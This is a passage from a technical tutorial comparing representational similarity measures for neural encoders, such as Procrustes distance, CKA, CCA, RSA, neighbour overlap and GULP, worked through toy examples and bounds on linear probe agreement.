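The nuclear norm ‖·‖∗ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. If *Y*ᵀ*X* has the singular value decomposition *USV*ᵀ, the best rotation is *Q* = *UV*ᵀ. The squared distance ranges from 0, for a perfect match, to 2.

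It is 2 − 200/101 = 0.02 for A and B, and 2 − 40/101 = 1.60 for A and C. Rotating C could line up its strong column with A's, but this wouldn't bring the tables closer because one column holds sentiment and the other holds topic.

If the encoders have different widths, the narrower table can be padded with columns of zeros. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) also describes a stricter version in which *Q* can only shuffle columns. This version tests whether the columns of two encoders match one to one.

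### Linear CKA

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed linear CKA as a measure for neural networks. As the previous section described, it compares two tables of dot products between texts. The same number also comes from dot products between columns:

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\langle XX^\top,\,YY^\top\rangle}{\|XX^\top\|\,\|YY^\top\|}=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|^2}{\|X^\top X\|\,\|Y^\top Y\|}$$

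The angle brackets mean multiplying two tables entry by entry and adding up the results. The left form uses *n* by *n* tables, while the right form uses tables whose dimensions are the encoders' widths, so the right form takes much less computation when there are many texts.

A and B score 10,000/10,001 = 0.9999, and A and C score 200/10,001 = 0.02. Rotation, uniform scaling and shifts leave CKA unchanged, but stretching some directions more than others changes it. Kornblith and colleagues also tried replacing the dot product with an RBF kernel, which decreases with distance. Most of their results barely changed, so nearly everyone uses the linear version.

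### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience and also compares relations between texts. It lists the similarity or distance of every pair of texts under each encoder, then correlates the two lists. In the original version, as Klabunde and colleagues describe it, the similarity of two texts is the correlation between their vectors, and Spearman's rank correlation compares the lists. Correlating two vectors involves subtracting each vector's average across columns. That average depends on the axes, so this version isn't invariant to rotation, although RSA with Euclidean distances is.

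With four texts there are six pairs:

| Pairs | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 and 3–4 (same topic) | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1–3 and 2–4 (same sentiment) | 10 | 10.05 | 1 |
| 1–4 and 2–3 (same formality) | 10.05 | 10 | 10.05 |

The rank correlation is 0.5 both for A and B and for A and C, because ranks treat the tiny difference between 10 and 10.05 the same as the large one between 1 and 10. Ordinary correlation of the same distances gives 1.00 for A and B and −0.49 for A and C.

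RSA and CKA are closely related. Subtracting the row means and then the column means from a table of squared distances gives −2 times the table of centred dot products. The cosine similarity between two tables centred this way is therefore CKA. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* uses this link to apply its analysis of CKA to centred RSA.

### Nearest-neighbour overlap

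Neighbour overlap, from the previous section, is the share of each text's *k* nearest neighbours that two encoders have in common. A variant, the Jaccard similarity, divides the number of shared neighbours by the size of the combined set instead of by *k*. With *N_X*(*i*) and *N_Y*(*i*) as text *i*'s neighbours under the two encoders, the scores are:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{|N_X(i)\cup N_Y(i)|}$$

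With *k* = 1, A and B share all their neighbours, because in both, each text's nearest neighbour is the other text on its topic. C pairs texts by sentiment and shares no neighbours with A. With *k* = 2, the ranking reverses. A and C share all their neighbours, because in both, each text's neighbours are the text with the same topic and the text with the same sentiment, while A and B share only half. Real collections are larger and the effect is rarely this stark, but *k* always determines the scale at which similarity is measured.

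These measures use only the order of the distances. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that CKA can change even when two encoders rank all distances identically. For example, scaling A's sentiment column from *u₂* to 9*u₂* keeps its six distances in the same order, so neighbour overlap with the original A stays at 1, but CKA drops to 0.78. A hybrid called CKNNA restricts CKA's sums to pairs of texts that are near neighbours under both encoders. *RL's Razor* (2025), a study of forgetting during fine-tuning, gives its formula.

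### Symmetry and the triangle inequality

A distance obeys the triangle inequality if going from B to C directly is never longer than going through A. Without this property, two encoders can both be close to a third and still be far from each other, which undermines methods such as clustering. A metric is a distance that is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. Williams and colleagues show that minimising an ordinary distance over rotations and reflections always gives a metric, so Procrustes distance is a metric.

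The square of this distance is not a metric, because it violates the triangle inequality. The squared distance between B and C is 1.80, but the squared distances through A add up to only 0.02 + 1.60 = 1.62. The unsquared distances satisfy the inequality, since 1.34 is less than 0.14 + 1.27. 1 − CKA also violates it, at 0.990 between B and C but only 0.980 through A. Williams and colleagues point out that CKA is the cosine of an angle between two tables, so the angle, arccos(CKA), is a metric. The arccosine of the mean canonical correlation is also a metric.

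They also counted how often violations of the triangle inequality occur in practice, using one minus the cosine of the Procrustes angle, which equals half the squared normalised distance. Among 100,000 randomly chosen pairs of image networks, 10,128 were involved in at least one violation, and among 1,128 pairs of mouse brain regions, 17 were. Rank-based RSA gave 14 violations on the brain regions. Taking an arccosine or a square root takes almost no computation and is worth doing before clustering encoders.

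| Measure | A–B | A–C | Changes that leave the score the same | Symmetric | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.99 | 1 | Rotation, scaling, shift; any affine map of the predictor | No | No |
| CCA (either average) | 0.5 | 1 | Any invertible affine map | Yes | Mean version, after arccos |
| SVCCA (99%) | 1 | 0 | Rotation, scaling, shift | Yes | No |
| PWCCA | 0.91 | 1 | Scaling, shift; any affine map of the second encoder | No | No |
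| Procrustes (squared, 0 is best) | 0.02 | 1.60 | Rotation, scaling, shift | Yes | After square root |
| Linear CKA | 0.9999 | 0.02 | Rotation, scaling, shift | Yes | After arccos |
| RSA (Euclidean, Spearman) | 0.5 | 0.5 | Rotation, scaling, shift | Yes | No |
| Neighbour overlap, *k* = 1 | 1 | 0 | Rotation, scaling; shift only with Euclidean distance | Yes | As 1 − overlap |
| Neighbour overlap, *k* = 2 | 0.5 | 1 | As above | Yes | As 1 − overlap |

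### Why CKA and CCA reverse

Kornblith and colleagues rewrite both measures in terms of principal components. Let *uᵢ* and *vⱼ* now stand for the patterns of *X*'s and *Y*'s components, and *λᵢ* and *μⱼ* for their squared singular values:

$$R^2_{\text{CCA}}=\frac1p\sum_{i,j}\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2,\qquad \text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\mu_j\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

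CCA and CKA both add up the same overlaps between patterns. CCA weights them equally, while CKA weights each overlap by the product of the pattern's variances in the two encoders. For A and B, the shared topic pattern contributes 100 × 100 = 10,000 to CKA's numerator, whereas a shared sentiment column would have added 1 × 1 = 1. A and C share both patterns, but each is strong in one encoder and faint in the other, so each contributes only 100 × 1 = 100.

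Procrustes distance falls in between. It weights a shared pattern by the product of its strengths, so variance counts once instead of twice. Losing the sentiment column lowers similarity by 1/101 of its maximum under Procrustes and by 1/10,001 under CKA. CKA's heavier weighting of variance helps explain why its score barely changed when Ding and colleagues deleted most of BERT's principal components.

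Williams and colleagues describe a dial between the two extremes. Before computing the Procrustes angle, they partly even out the strengths of the components:

$$X_\alpha = X\left(\alpha I+(1-\alpha)(X^\top X)^{-1/2}\right)$$

At *α* = 1 the table is unchanged. At *α* = 0 every component has the same strength, and the cosine of the angle equals the mean canonical correlation. In the example, the strong column of each encoder gets strength *a* = 1 + 9*α*, and the faint column keeps strength 1. The cosine is then *a*²/(*a*² + 1) for A and B, and 2*a*/(*a*² + 1) for A and C.

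| *α* | A–B | A–C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1/9 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1/2 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.20 |

C is closer to A than B is when *α* is below 1/9, and B is closer when *α* is above 1/9. Using more texts wouldn't settle which is right, because the disagreement is about how much weight to give variance.

### Should a measure ignore stretching?

Klabunde and colleagues trace the case for ignoring all invertible linear maps to Raghu and colleagues, who introduced SVCCA. A neural network layer usually multiplies its input by a weight matrix. If we replace the representation *X* with *XM*, for an invertible matrix *M*, and the next layer's weights *W* with *M*⁻¹*W*, the product stays the same and so does the network's output. Since the next layer can undo *M* in this way, applying *M* seems to make no difference.

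One of Kornblith and colleagues' three objections rests on a theorem about encoders that are at least as wide as the number of texts, *n*. If the tables of representations from two such encoders both have rank *n*, meaning that their columns span every possible pattern over the texts, an invertible linear map turns one table into the other. A measure that ignores such maps must give both tables the same score against any third one. After centring, rank *n* − 1 is enough. With 700 texts, CCA between two 768-column encoders will therefore normally be exactly 1, even if one is untrained. This is an extreme form of the small-sample inflation described in the previous section.

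Training isn't invariant to stretching. Gradient descent, the usual training method, learns fastest along the directions of highest variance, at least in linear models, so a network trained on a stretched representation can end up with a different solution. Rotating the input of a linear model doesn't affect training in this way.

They also argue that the size of a direction is informative. Networks that start from different random weights develop similar large components, and distances between examples, which depend mostly on those components, are useful in practice. CCA gives the same score whether two encoders match only in large components or only in small ones. For example, an encoder with columns 10*u₃* and *u₂* shares only a small sentiment component with A. Its CCA with A is 0.5, the same as B's, but its CKA with A is 0.0001.

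Kornblith and colleagues show that a measure cannot ignore rotations, reflections and the scale of each column without also ignoring every other invertible linear map. This is because any invertible linear map is a rotation or reflection, followed by a rescaling of the columns, followed by another rotation or reflection.

To test the measures, they trained ten image networks with the same ten-layer design, starting from different random weights. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer of another and checked whether it was in the same position. They left out the output layer, so guessing among the other nine would succeed about 11% of the time.

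| Measure | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| SVCCA (mean squared / mean) | 15.1% / 9.9% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| CCA (mean squared / mean) | 10.6% / 1.4% |

This is strong evidence about convolutional image networks, but it transfers poorly to language encoders. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on Transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT, where all layers have the same width. Every measure did better than chance, and mean squared CCA was among the best. The large gap on image networks may therefore be partly due to their layers' unequal widths. The test also assumes that layers in the same position should be the most alike, which is plausible, but it does not measure performance on tasks.

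An unregularised linear probe has exactly the invariance that Kornblith and colleagues reject. A probe with weights *M*⁻¹*W* on *XM* computes the same outputs as one with weights *W* on *X*. Any output such a probe can compute from A, another can compute from C, so a measure meant to predict the accuracy of these probes should score A and C as identical. The theorem about wide encoders also reflects how probes behave. If two encoders' tables both have rank *n*, a linear probe on either table can fit any labels on those *n* texts. The encoders are therefore equivalent for fitting those texts, but this doesn't indicate how the probes will perform on new ones.

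A direction's size also does not show how much it matters to a task. Csiszárik and colleagues connected pairs of image networks through a narrow linear layer and found that the size of a principal component did not directly match the information it carried. The case against CCA is therefore strong when there are few texts, or when the encoder's users rely on distances or on further training, but weak when they will fit an unregularised probe to plenty of labelled data.

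### How a few texts can change CKA

CKA's emphasis on variance also makes it sensitive to texts that lie far from the rest. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, take a table *X*, keep a subset *S* of its rows fixed and move all the other rows a distance *c* in a single direction. They then prove what happens to the CKA between the original and the altered table as *c* grows:

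$$\lim_{c\to\infty}\text{CKA}=\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\text{mean of }S\|^2}{\text{mean of }\|x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{\gamma}$$

Here *ρ* is the fraction of texts in *S*, which is at most one half, and *γ* is the participation ratio from the previous section. The limit does not depend on the direction of the move.

The theorem also covers the case where only one text's vector moves. If that vector has average length, the limit of CKA is √*γ*/(*n* − 1). With 10,000 texts and a participation ratio of 100, CKA falls to 0.001 even though the other 9,999 vectors haven't changed.

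Moving a whole class can have a similar effect without harming a classifier. Suppose a classifier on encoder C separates football from cooking by checking whether the first column is positive. If both football texts move far along the second column, the first column doesn't change, so the classifier still gets every text right with the same margin. But CKA between the old and new versions of C falls towards 0.01, while CCA stays at 1. In general, moving a group of texts in one direction changes only one of an encoder's independent directions, so for a 768-column encoder of full rank, at least 767 of the canonical correlations remain 1.

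The limit isn't always this low. Moving the football texts in encoder A in the same way leaves CKA close to 1, because topic already accounts for nearly all of A's variance.

Davari and colleagues confirmed the effect on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. They moved a subset of 10,000 image vectors without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA dropped to nearly zero, while one linear classifier still labelled more than 90% of both the original and the moved vectors correctly. Moving a single image's vector also lowered CKA, but it had to move much farther.

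They then trained networks to produce chosen CKA scores between their layers while keeping their outputs the same. Accuracy was 85.9% before this training and between 85.3% and 85.7% after it, even when the map of scores between layers had to form a Christmas tree or a goblin. In one altered network that they inspected, training had pushed part of a single class away from everything else, as the theorem would suggest.

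These results show that CKA can differ greatly between networks that behave alike, but not how often this happens when nobody is trying to cause it. Davari and colleagues say that such changes may never arise in many applications. They urge caution mainly when a model's origin is unknown, and recommend using several measures, including Procrustes distance. But Procrustes distance doesn't solve this problem. If one text of average length out of 10,000 moves far enough, the squared distance between the old and new tables approaches 1.98, out of a maximum of 2. Neighbour overlap is much safer here, because one distant text can only affect its own neighbour list and the lists it used to be on.

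Redundant columns and noise can also lower CKA. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplicating columns can push CKA to zero between networks that compute the same function. If encoder A held 100 copies of its sentiment column instead of one, its CKA with the original would be 0.71, and with 10,000 copies it would be 0.02. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that strong irrelevant noise in one of two otherwise identical representations reduces CKA to at most the order of √(*k*/*P*), where *k* is the number of directions in the clean representation and *P* is the number of inputs. For 10 directions and 1,000 inputs, that is about 0.1.

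### Matching the measure to the question

The table below starts from what someone wants to know about two encoders and gives the changes that a suitable measure should ignore.

| Question | Changes to ignore | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Can the second encoder replace the first under an already trained classifier? | None | Direct difference between the vectors |
| Do individual columns match? | Shuffling | Procrustes restricted to shuffles |
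| Do unregularised linear probes have the same information to work with? | Any invertible affine map | CCA, with far more texts than columns |
| Does one encoder contain everything the other does? | Any affine map of the predicting encoder | Linear regression, in that direction |
| Will probes that penalise large weights do equally well? | Rotation, shift | Procrustes with partly evened-out strengths |
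| Do the encoders arrange texts alike on the whole? | Rotation, scaling, shift | Procrustes; CKA if only the strongest directions matter |
| Will a search return the same documents? | Anything that keeps the order of the nearest texts | Neighbour overlap, with the search engine's own similarity and *k* |
| Which of many encoders form groups? | Rotation, scaling, shift | Unsquared Procrustes distance or arccos(CKA) |

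## What a similarity score guarantees about linear classifiers

A similarity measure may suit a question without guaranteeing anything about the answer. Someone who plans to fit linear probes to one of two encoders would want a bound on how much the two encoders' results could differ on any task. Such bounds exist for regression probes, both for the worst task and for an average one.

Encoders A and B from the previous section show why the limit matters. Their CKA is 0.9999, and both encode topic strongly, but A also encodes sentiment weakly, while B encodes formality weakly. Suppose a probe must predict sentiment, labelled +1 for positive texts and −1 for negative ones. A least-squares regression on A predicts every label exactly. On B, the best it can do is predict 0 for every text, and a logistic regression gives every text a 50% chance of being positive.

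In practice most probes include a penalty on large weights, which changes the picture. Ridge regression chooses the weights *w* that minimise the mean squared error plus *λ*‖*w*‖², where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Its effect is simple to describe with principal components. If a component has variance *σ*², the regression multiplies that component's part of the unpenalised prediction by

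$$s=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\lambda}$$

Ridge regression leaves strong components almost unchanged and shrinks weak ones towards zero. The table gives the share of each label's variance that the regression explains when every encoder is scaled to a total variance of 1.

| Label | Penalty *λ* | From A | From B | From C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Topic | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
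| Topic | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Sentiment | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sentiment | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Sentiment | 1 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.75 |

A and C are interchangeable without a penalty, while B differs from both. With a penalty of 1, A and B give nearly the same results on both labels.

### The worst case over all targets

Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *GULP*, turn this comparison into a distance. (The name stands for "GULP is Uniform Linear Probing".) They centre both encoders, scale them to a total variance of 1, and consider every possible target *η*, meaning any rule that assigns a number to each text, as long as its mean square is at most 1. For each target they fit one ridge regression per encoder with the same penalty. The distance is the largest disagreement between the two sets of predictions:

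$$d_\lambda(X,Y)=\sup_{\eta}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\eta_X-\hat\eta_Y)^2\big]}$$

Here *η̂_X* and *η̂_Y* are the predictions from the two encoders, and the average is over texts. The supremum (sup) is the largest value that any target can produce or approach.

The root-mean-square errors of the two probes also can't differ by more than the distance *d_λ*, by the triangle inequality. If the distance is 0.1 and the first encoder's probe has an error of 0.4 on some task, the second's error lies between 0.3 and 0.5. We can work out this range without fitting the second probe.

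Searching through all targets is impossible, so Boix-Adserà and colleagues give a formula that needs only covariances. Let Σ_X and Σ_Y be the covariance matrices of the two encoders' columns, Σ_XY the covariances between the columns of one and the columns of the other, and *R_X* = (Σ_X + *λI*)⁻¹, with *R_Y* defined likewise. The formula is

$$\hat d_\lambda^{\,2}=\operatorname{tr}(R_X\Sigma_XR_X\Sigma_X)+\operatorname{tr}(R_Y\Sigma_YR_Y\Sigma_Y)-2\operatorname{tr}(R_X\Sigma_{XY}R_Y\Sigma_{XY}^\top)$$

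In terms of the components' patterns *uᵢ* and *vⱼ*, with *sᵢ* and *tⱼ* as their shrinkage factors, this becomes

$$\hat d_\lambda^{\,2}=\sum_i s_i^2+\sum_j t_j^2-2\sum_{i,j}s_i\,t_j\,\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2$$

These are the same overlaps between patterns that CCA and CKA add up. At *λ* = 0 all the factors are 1, and for two encoders with *k* columns each the formula reduces to 2*k*(1 − *R*²_CCA), where *R*²_CCA is the mean squared canonical correlation. When *λ* is very large, *sᵢ* is close to *σᵢ*²/*λ* and the formula weights patterns by variance, as CKA does. If the two encoders also have equally large covariance matrices, the squared distance is then proportional to 1 − CKA. Increasing *λ*, the penalty that the probes will use, therefore moves the formula from CCA towards CKA.

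Because the representations are centred and scaled, shifting or uniformly scaling them does not change GULP, and neither does rotating or reflecting them. With any positive penalty, GULP is zero only if one encoder's centred and scaled representations are a rotation or reflection of the other's, excluding directions without variance. With zero penalty, GULP is zero whenever an invertible linear map relates the two. GULP is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality.

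### The formula is an upper bound

The supremum for A and B is simple enough to compute by hand. They represent topic identically, so their predictions can disagree only on the sentiment and formality parts of a target. A predicts the sentiment part scaled by the shrinkage factor *s* = 1/(1 + 101*λ*), and B predicts the formality part scaled by the same factor. The largest disagreement is therefore *s*, and a pure sentiment target reaches it. For A and C, the largest disagreement is the difference between the shrinkage factors of the strong and weak columns.

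| Penalty *λ* | A–B, largest disagreement | A–B, formula | A–C, largest disagreement | A–C, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 1.16 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.49 | 0.69 |

The formula is too large by a factor of √2 whenever the distance is nonzero. The error comes from a step in the proof by Boix-Adserà and colleagues that moves the supremum inside the average over texts. This step allows a different worst target for each text, but the definition uses a single target that is worst over all texts together.

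In general, the difference between the two sets of predictions is a linear function of the target. The definition uses the largest singular value of that function, while the formula takes the square root of the sum of all the squared singular values. The formula therefore never gives a smaller value than the definition, so the guarantee still holds. If the formula gives 0.1, no target produces a disagreement above 0.1. The structural properties also still hold, since both quantities are norms of the same difference.

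A large value from the formula doesn't show that two encoders disagree much on some task. For encoders with *k* and *l* columns, the formula may exceed the true worst case by a factor of up to √(*k* + *l*), which is about 39 for two encoders with 768 columns each. The true worst case never exceeds 1, so a formula value of 3 gives no guarantee. Computing the largest singular value directly gives the exact worst case.

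The table also shows that the closer match to A depends on the penalty, changing from C to B as *λ* rises past about 0.0101. The disagreement between A and C grows with the penalty at first, then falls because a heavy penalty shrinks all predictions towards zero. A small distance at a large penalty may therefore reflect only this shrinkage.

### From predicted numbers to labels

A classifier turns a predicted number into a label, usually by checking its sign, so a guarantee that two probes predict similar numbers may not hold for their labels. At a penalty of 1, the sentiment probe on A predicts ±0.0098 and the probe on B predicts 0. These predictions are very close, but the sign of A's prediction is right for every text, while B's prediction has no sign from which to choose a label.

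The guarantee carries over to labels when the predictions are well away from zero. Suppose the distance is *d*. If the first probe's prediction for a text is at least *m* from zero and the second probe gives the opposite label, the two predictions differ by at least *m*. Such texts can make up at most *d*²/*m*² of all texts, which is 4% when *d* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.5.

GULP's guarantee has three other conditions that are easy to overlook. GULP describes regressions fitted with unlimited data, so a probe trained on 500 labelled reviews adds sampling error. It assumes the same penalty for both encoders, although many users tune the penalty separately for each. It also takes the worst case over targets but an average over texts, so a small distance on ordinary MNLI sentences does not limit disagreement over sentences built like those in HANS.

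The distance itself also has to come from a sample. For vectors of length at most 1 and a penalty below 1, Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that the error in the squared distance is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\lambda^3}\sqrt{\frac{\log((k+l)/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability 1 − *δ*, where *n* is the number of texts. At *λ* = 0.01 the first factor is a million, which makes the bound useless for any realistic sample. Their experiments look much better. Two independent estimates for pairs of image networks had an average relative error below 2% from 2,000 images upwards.

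### The average over random targets

Few users will face the worst possible target. In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) instead study how well two encoders' probes agree on average across targets, and find that several familiar similarity measures already quantify this.

For a target *z* with one value per text, they choose the weights *w* that maximise

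$$\frac1n z^\top Xw-\frac12\,w^\top(a\Sigma_X+bI)\,w$$

The first term rewards predictions that line up with the target. The second penalises large predictions, in proportion to *a*, and large weights, in proportion to *b*. With *a* = 1 and *b* = *λ* this is ridge regression. The best weights are

$$w^*=\frac1n(a\Sigma_X+bI)^{-1}X^\top z$$

and the resulting probe multiplies the part of the target along each component by *σ*²/(*aσ*² + *b*). The similarity of two encoders on one target is the dot product of their predictions. Harvey and colleagues average this over random targets and, for CKA and CCA, divide by the average size of the predictions.

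| Penalty | Measure that results | Factor for A's topic column | Factor for A's sentiment column |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 1, *b* = 0 | Mean squared CCA | 1 | 1 |
| *a* = 1, *b* = 0.01 | GULP formula (from squared differences) | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| *a* = 0, *b* = 1 | Linear CKA | 0.99 | 0.01 |

CKA corresponds to a probe that never corrects for how much a column varies. For a label with equally many +1s and −1s, *Xᵀz*/*n* is half the difference between the two classes' mean vectors, so CKA describes the average agreement of difference-of-means probes, which make no such correction. On A, the output of such a probe is 100 times as large for a topic label as for a sentiment label, so losing sentiment altogether barely changes the average. The score of 0.9999 is therefore correct for difference-of-means probes, but it doesn't measure what a user fitting unpenalised probes would want to know.

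The results assume that the target values for different texts are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Under this assumption, the average squared disagreement between ridge probes, summed over the texts, equals the square of the GULP formula. The formula is therefore exact for the average case, although it overstates the worst case. For A and B without a penalty, dividing by the number of texts gives an average squared disagreement of 2/4 = 0.5 per text, compared with 1 in the worst case.

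### Bounds from Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance doesn't equal an average of this kind, but Harvey and colleagues prove that it constrains one. The statement is simplest for *a* = 0 and *b* equal to the encoder's total variance, where it applies to the normalised Procrustes distance *P* from the previous section:

$$\frac{P^4}{r}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\,\|Xw^*-Yv^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac{4P^2-P^4}{r}$$

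The middle term is the average squared disagreement, summed over texts, when the second encoder's weights are *v**. The number *r*, which is at least 2, is the same participation ratio used earlier for the effective number of dimensions, here computed for the difference between the two encoders' tables of dot products.

Both bounds are tight, and the three small encoders reach them. For A and B, *P*² is 0.02 and the average disagreement is 0.0002, which equals the lower bound. For A and C, *P*² is 1.60 and the average disagreement is 1.92, which equals the upper bound.

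A small Procrustes distance therefore guarantees a small average disagreement. The reverse holds only when *r* is small. If the encoders differ a little in many directions, say with *r* = 100, the average disagreement can't exceed 0.04 even when the Procrustes distance is at its maximum. Procrustes distance is the stricter measure, which fits its lighter emphasis on the strongest components. The same kind of bound applies for other penalties, but only after rescaling the encoders' components to match the penalty, so the ordinary Procrustes distance gives little information about unpenalised probes.

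### Do real tasks resemble random targets?

If a target's values are random and uncorrelated, two paraphrases of the same review get unrelated labels. Almost no encoder could predict such a target on new texts, and an unpenalised probe with 768 columns, fitted to 10,000 texts, would explain only about 8% of the target's variance even on those texts. Real labels are much more regular, so an average over random targets includes very many tasks that nobody will set.

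In an appendix, Harvey and colleagues sketch a way round this by drawing targets that vary smoothly between similar texts. The average then gives more weight to some patterns than others, so it depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the encoders. For unpenalised probes on A and B, it is 0.5 if topic, sentiment and formality contribute equally to the targets, 0.95 if topic contributes 90% and the other two share the rest, and 0.18 if topic contributes only 10%.

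Several studies suggest that real labels follow the strong patterns. *Label Alignment Regularization for Distribution Shift* (2022) examined a range of classification and regression tasks and found that a set of top singular vectors, small relative to the rank of the data, captured a large part of the labels. *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2020) shows that a target concentrated in the strongest patterns also needs less training data than one spread over weaker patterns. For language models, *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) reports that, for nearly every model and task, a column's variance correlates strongly with how well that column alone can solve the task. But those models had been fine-tuned on the tasks, and fine-tuning may have moved the label into the high-variance columns.

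*Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) reports a similar result, but it is weaker evidence. Difference-of-means probes did about as well on the first 64 principal components as on the full vectors. As the CKA case shows, such probes hardly use weak components, so removing them could not have made much difference. The study then restricts logistic probes to the same 64 components, and these probes could have used the discarded ones.

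There are clear exceptions, too. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) fitted probes that separate true from false statements and found that, across eight tasks, each probe's direction held between 0.5% and 29% of the model's variance. Even 0.5% is about 20 times the average direction's share in an encoder with 4,096 columns, but CKA would give it almost no weight beside a component with 30%. In the older word vectors, *On Dimensional Linguistic Properties of the Word Embedding Space* (2019) found that the variance of principal components was a poor guide to performance. For predicting the depth of a sentence's parse tree, the lowest-variance components beat the highest-variance ones in two of the three kinds of vector.

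Real tasks thus tend to depend more on strong components, but they also use weaker ones. CCA weights components equally, which probably exaggerates the differences users will notice, while CKA's weighting hides some of those differences. The parse-tree result is a reason for caution with tests such as HANS, where a classifier must use syntax to answer correctly.

### From fine-grained tasks to coarse ones

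Another way to get a guarantee is to start from one demanding task and extend the result to less demanding ones. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) defines two encoders as functionally similar on a task if, given one encoder's vector for a text, the other's vector adds no information about the label, and vice versa. Formally, each vector has zero conditional mutual information with the label, given the other vector.

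If this holds for star ratings from one to five, it also holds for telling good reviews from bad ones, because a vector that adds nothing about the rating adds nothing about a label computed from the rating. Similarly, similarity on MNLI's three labels implies similarity on the two-way question of whether the premise entails the hypothesis, but only for the same texts, so it implies nothing about HANS.

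The most fine-grained task is reconstructing the text itself. Almudévar and Ortega define representational similarity as functional similarity on this task. It is therefore sufficient for functional similarity on every task that depends only on the text, but it isn't necessary, because two encoders can match on one task and still differ in what other information they encode.

This version of the theory distinguishes almost no real encoders from each other. Most encoders give different texts different vectors, so a sufficiently powerful classifier could identify the text from either encoder's vector and compute any label. Even A and B are equivalent in this sense. In the four-text example, sentiment is positive exactly when B's two columns have the same sign, so multiplying the columns recovers it.

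Usable information removes this problem by allowing only a chosen family of predictors, such as linear classifiers. It is the lowest average log loss that the family can achieve on the label without an encoder's vectors, minus the lowest it can achieve with them. Without the vectors, the predictors can only guess from how common each label is.

For linear classifiers, A holds one bit of usable information about sentiment and B holds none. If the family also includes classifiers that can multiply columns, both hold one bit, so whether two encoders are similar depends on which classifiers are applied to them.

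Almudévar and Ortega extend the hierarchy to limited readers, but their proof has a gap. They infer equal losses on the coarse task from equal average losses on the fine one, which doesn't follow in general. Suppose reviews are positive or negative and also mild or strong, with all four combinations equally common. One encoder records only whether a review is positive, and the other records only whether it is strong. Each leaves one bit of uncertainty about the four-way label, so their losses are equal. On the coarse task of telling positive from negative, a classifier using the first encoder makes no errors, while one using the second does no better than chance. The inference is valid if the two classifiers give the same prediction for every text, which is a stronger requirement than equal loss.

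Representational similarity implies functional similarity when the match is exact and the classifier family allows for it. If an allowed map turns one encoder's vectors into the other's without error, and the family still contains each classifier after that map is put in front of it, then any classifier for the second encoder also works on the first. A and C meet these conditions for unpenalised linear probes. A near match may not preserve performance. B's columns explain 99% of A's variance, but the missing 1% is the whole sentiment column, and a probe can give that column a large weight.

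Their experiments compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image networks. As representational similarity approached 1, so did the share of pairs with high functional similarity. Many pairs also had high functional similarity without high representational similarity. On CIFAR-100, where 100 fine classes form 20 coarse ones, similarity on the coarse task was almost always at least as high as on the fine task. They attributed the rare exceptions to training noise, but some could be real because the proof has a gap. None of the tests used text or Transformers.

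### Other classifiers and fine-tuning

All the numerical guarantees above concern regressions with squared error. *Uniform Kernel Prober* (Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur, 2025) extends GULP's definition to kernel ridge regression, which can fit curved functions by comparing texts through a kernel. Changes to the representations that leave the kernel unchanged also leave this distance unchanged. Its formula has the same form as GULP's, so it is also an upper bound on the worst case. The choice of kernel can matter a lot. With a penalty of 0.001, the largest disagreement between A and B is 0.91 for linear probes but only about 0.04 with the RBF kernel exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖²/2), because kernel probes can recover sentiment from the combination of B's columns.

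No such result covers a small neural network placed on top of an encoder, or even logistic regression, the usual linear classifier. GULP has no closed formula for logistic regression, and in a preliminary test by Boix-Adserà and colleagues, GULP predicted differences between logistic probes no better than older measures did. Harvey and colleagues leave linear classifiers to future work.

The guarantee applies even less to full fine-tuning, which changes the encoder itself. The result depends on all the layers and on the course of training, not only on the vectors the encoder produced beforehand. The 100 BERT models of McCoy and colleagues were all the same encoder before fine-tuning, so the GULP distance between any two was exactly zero, yet their HANS scores differed widely afterward.

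## Mapping one encoder onto another with an affine transformation

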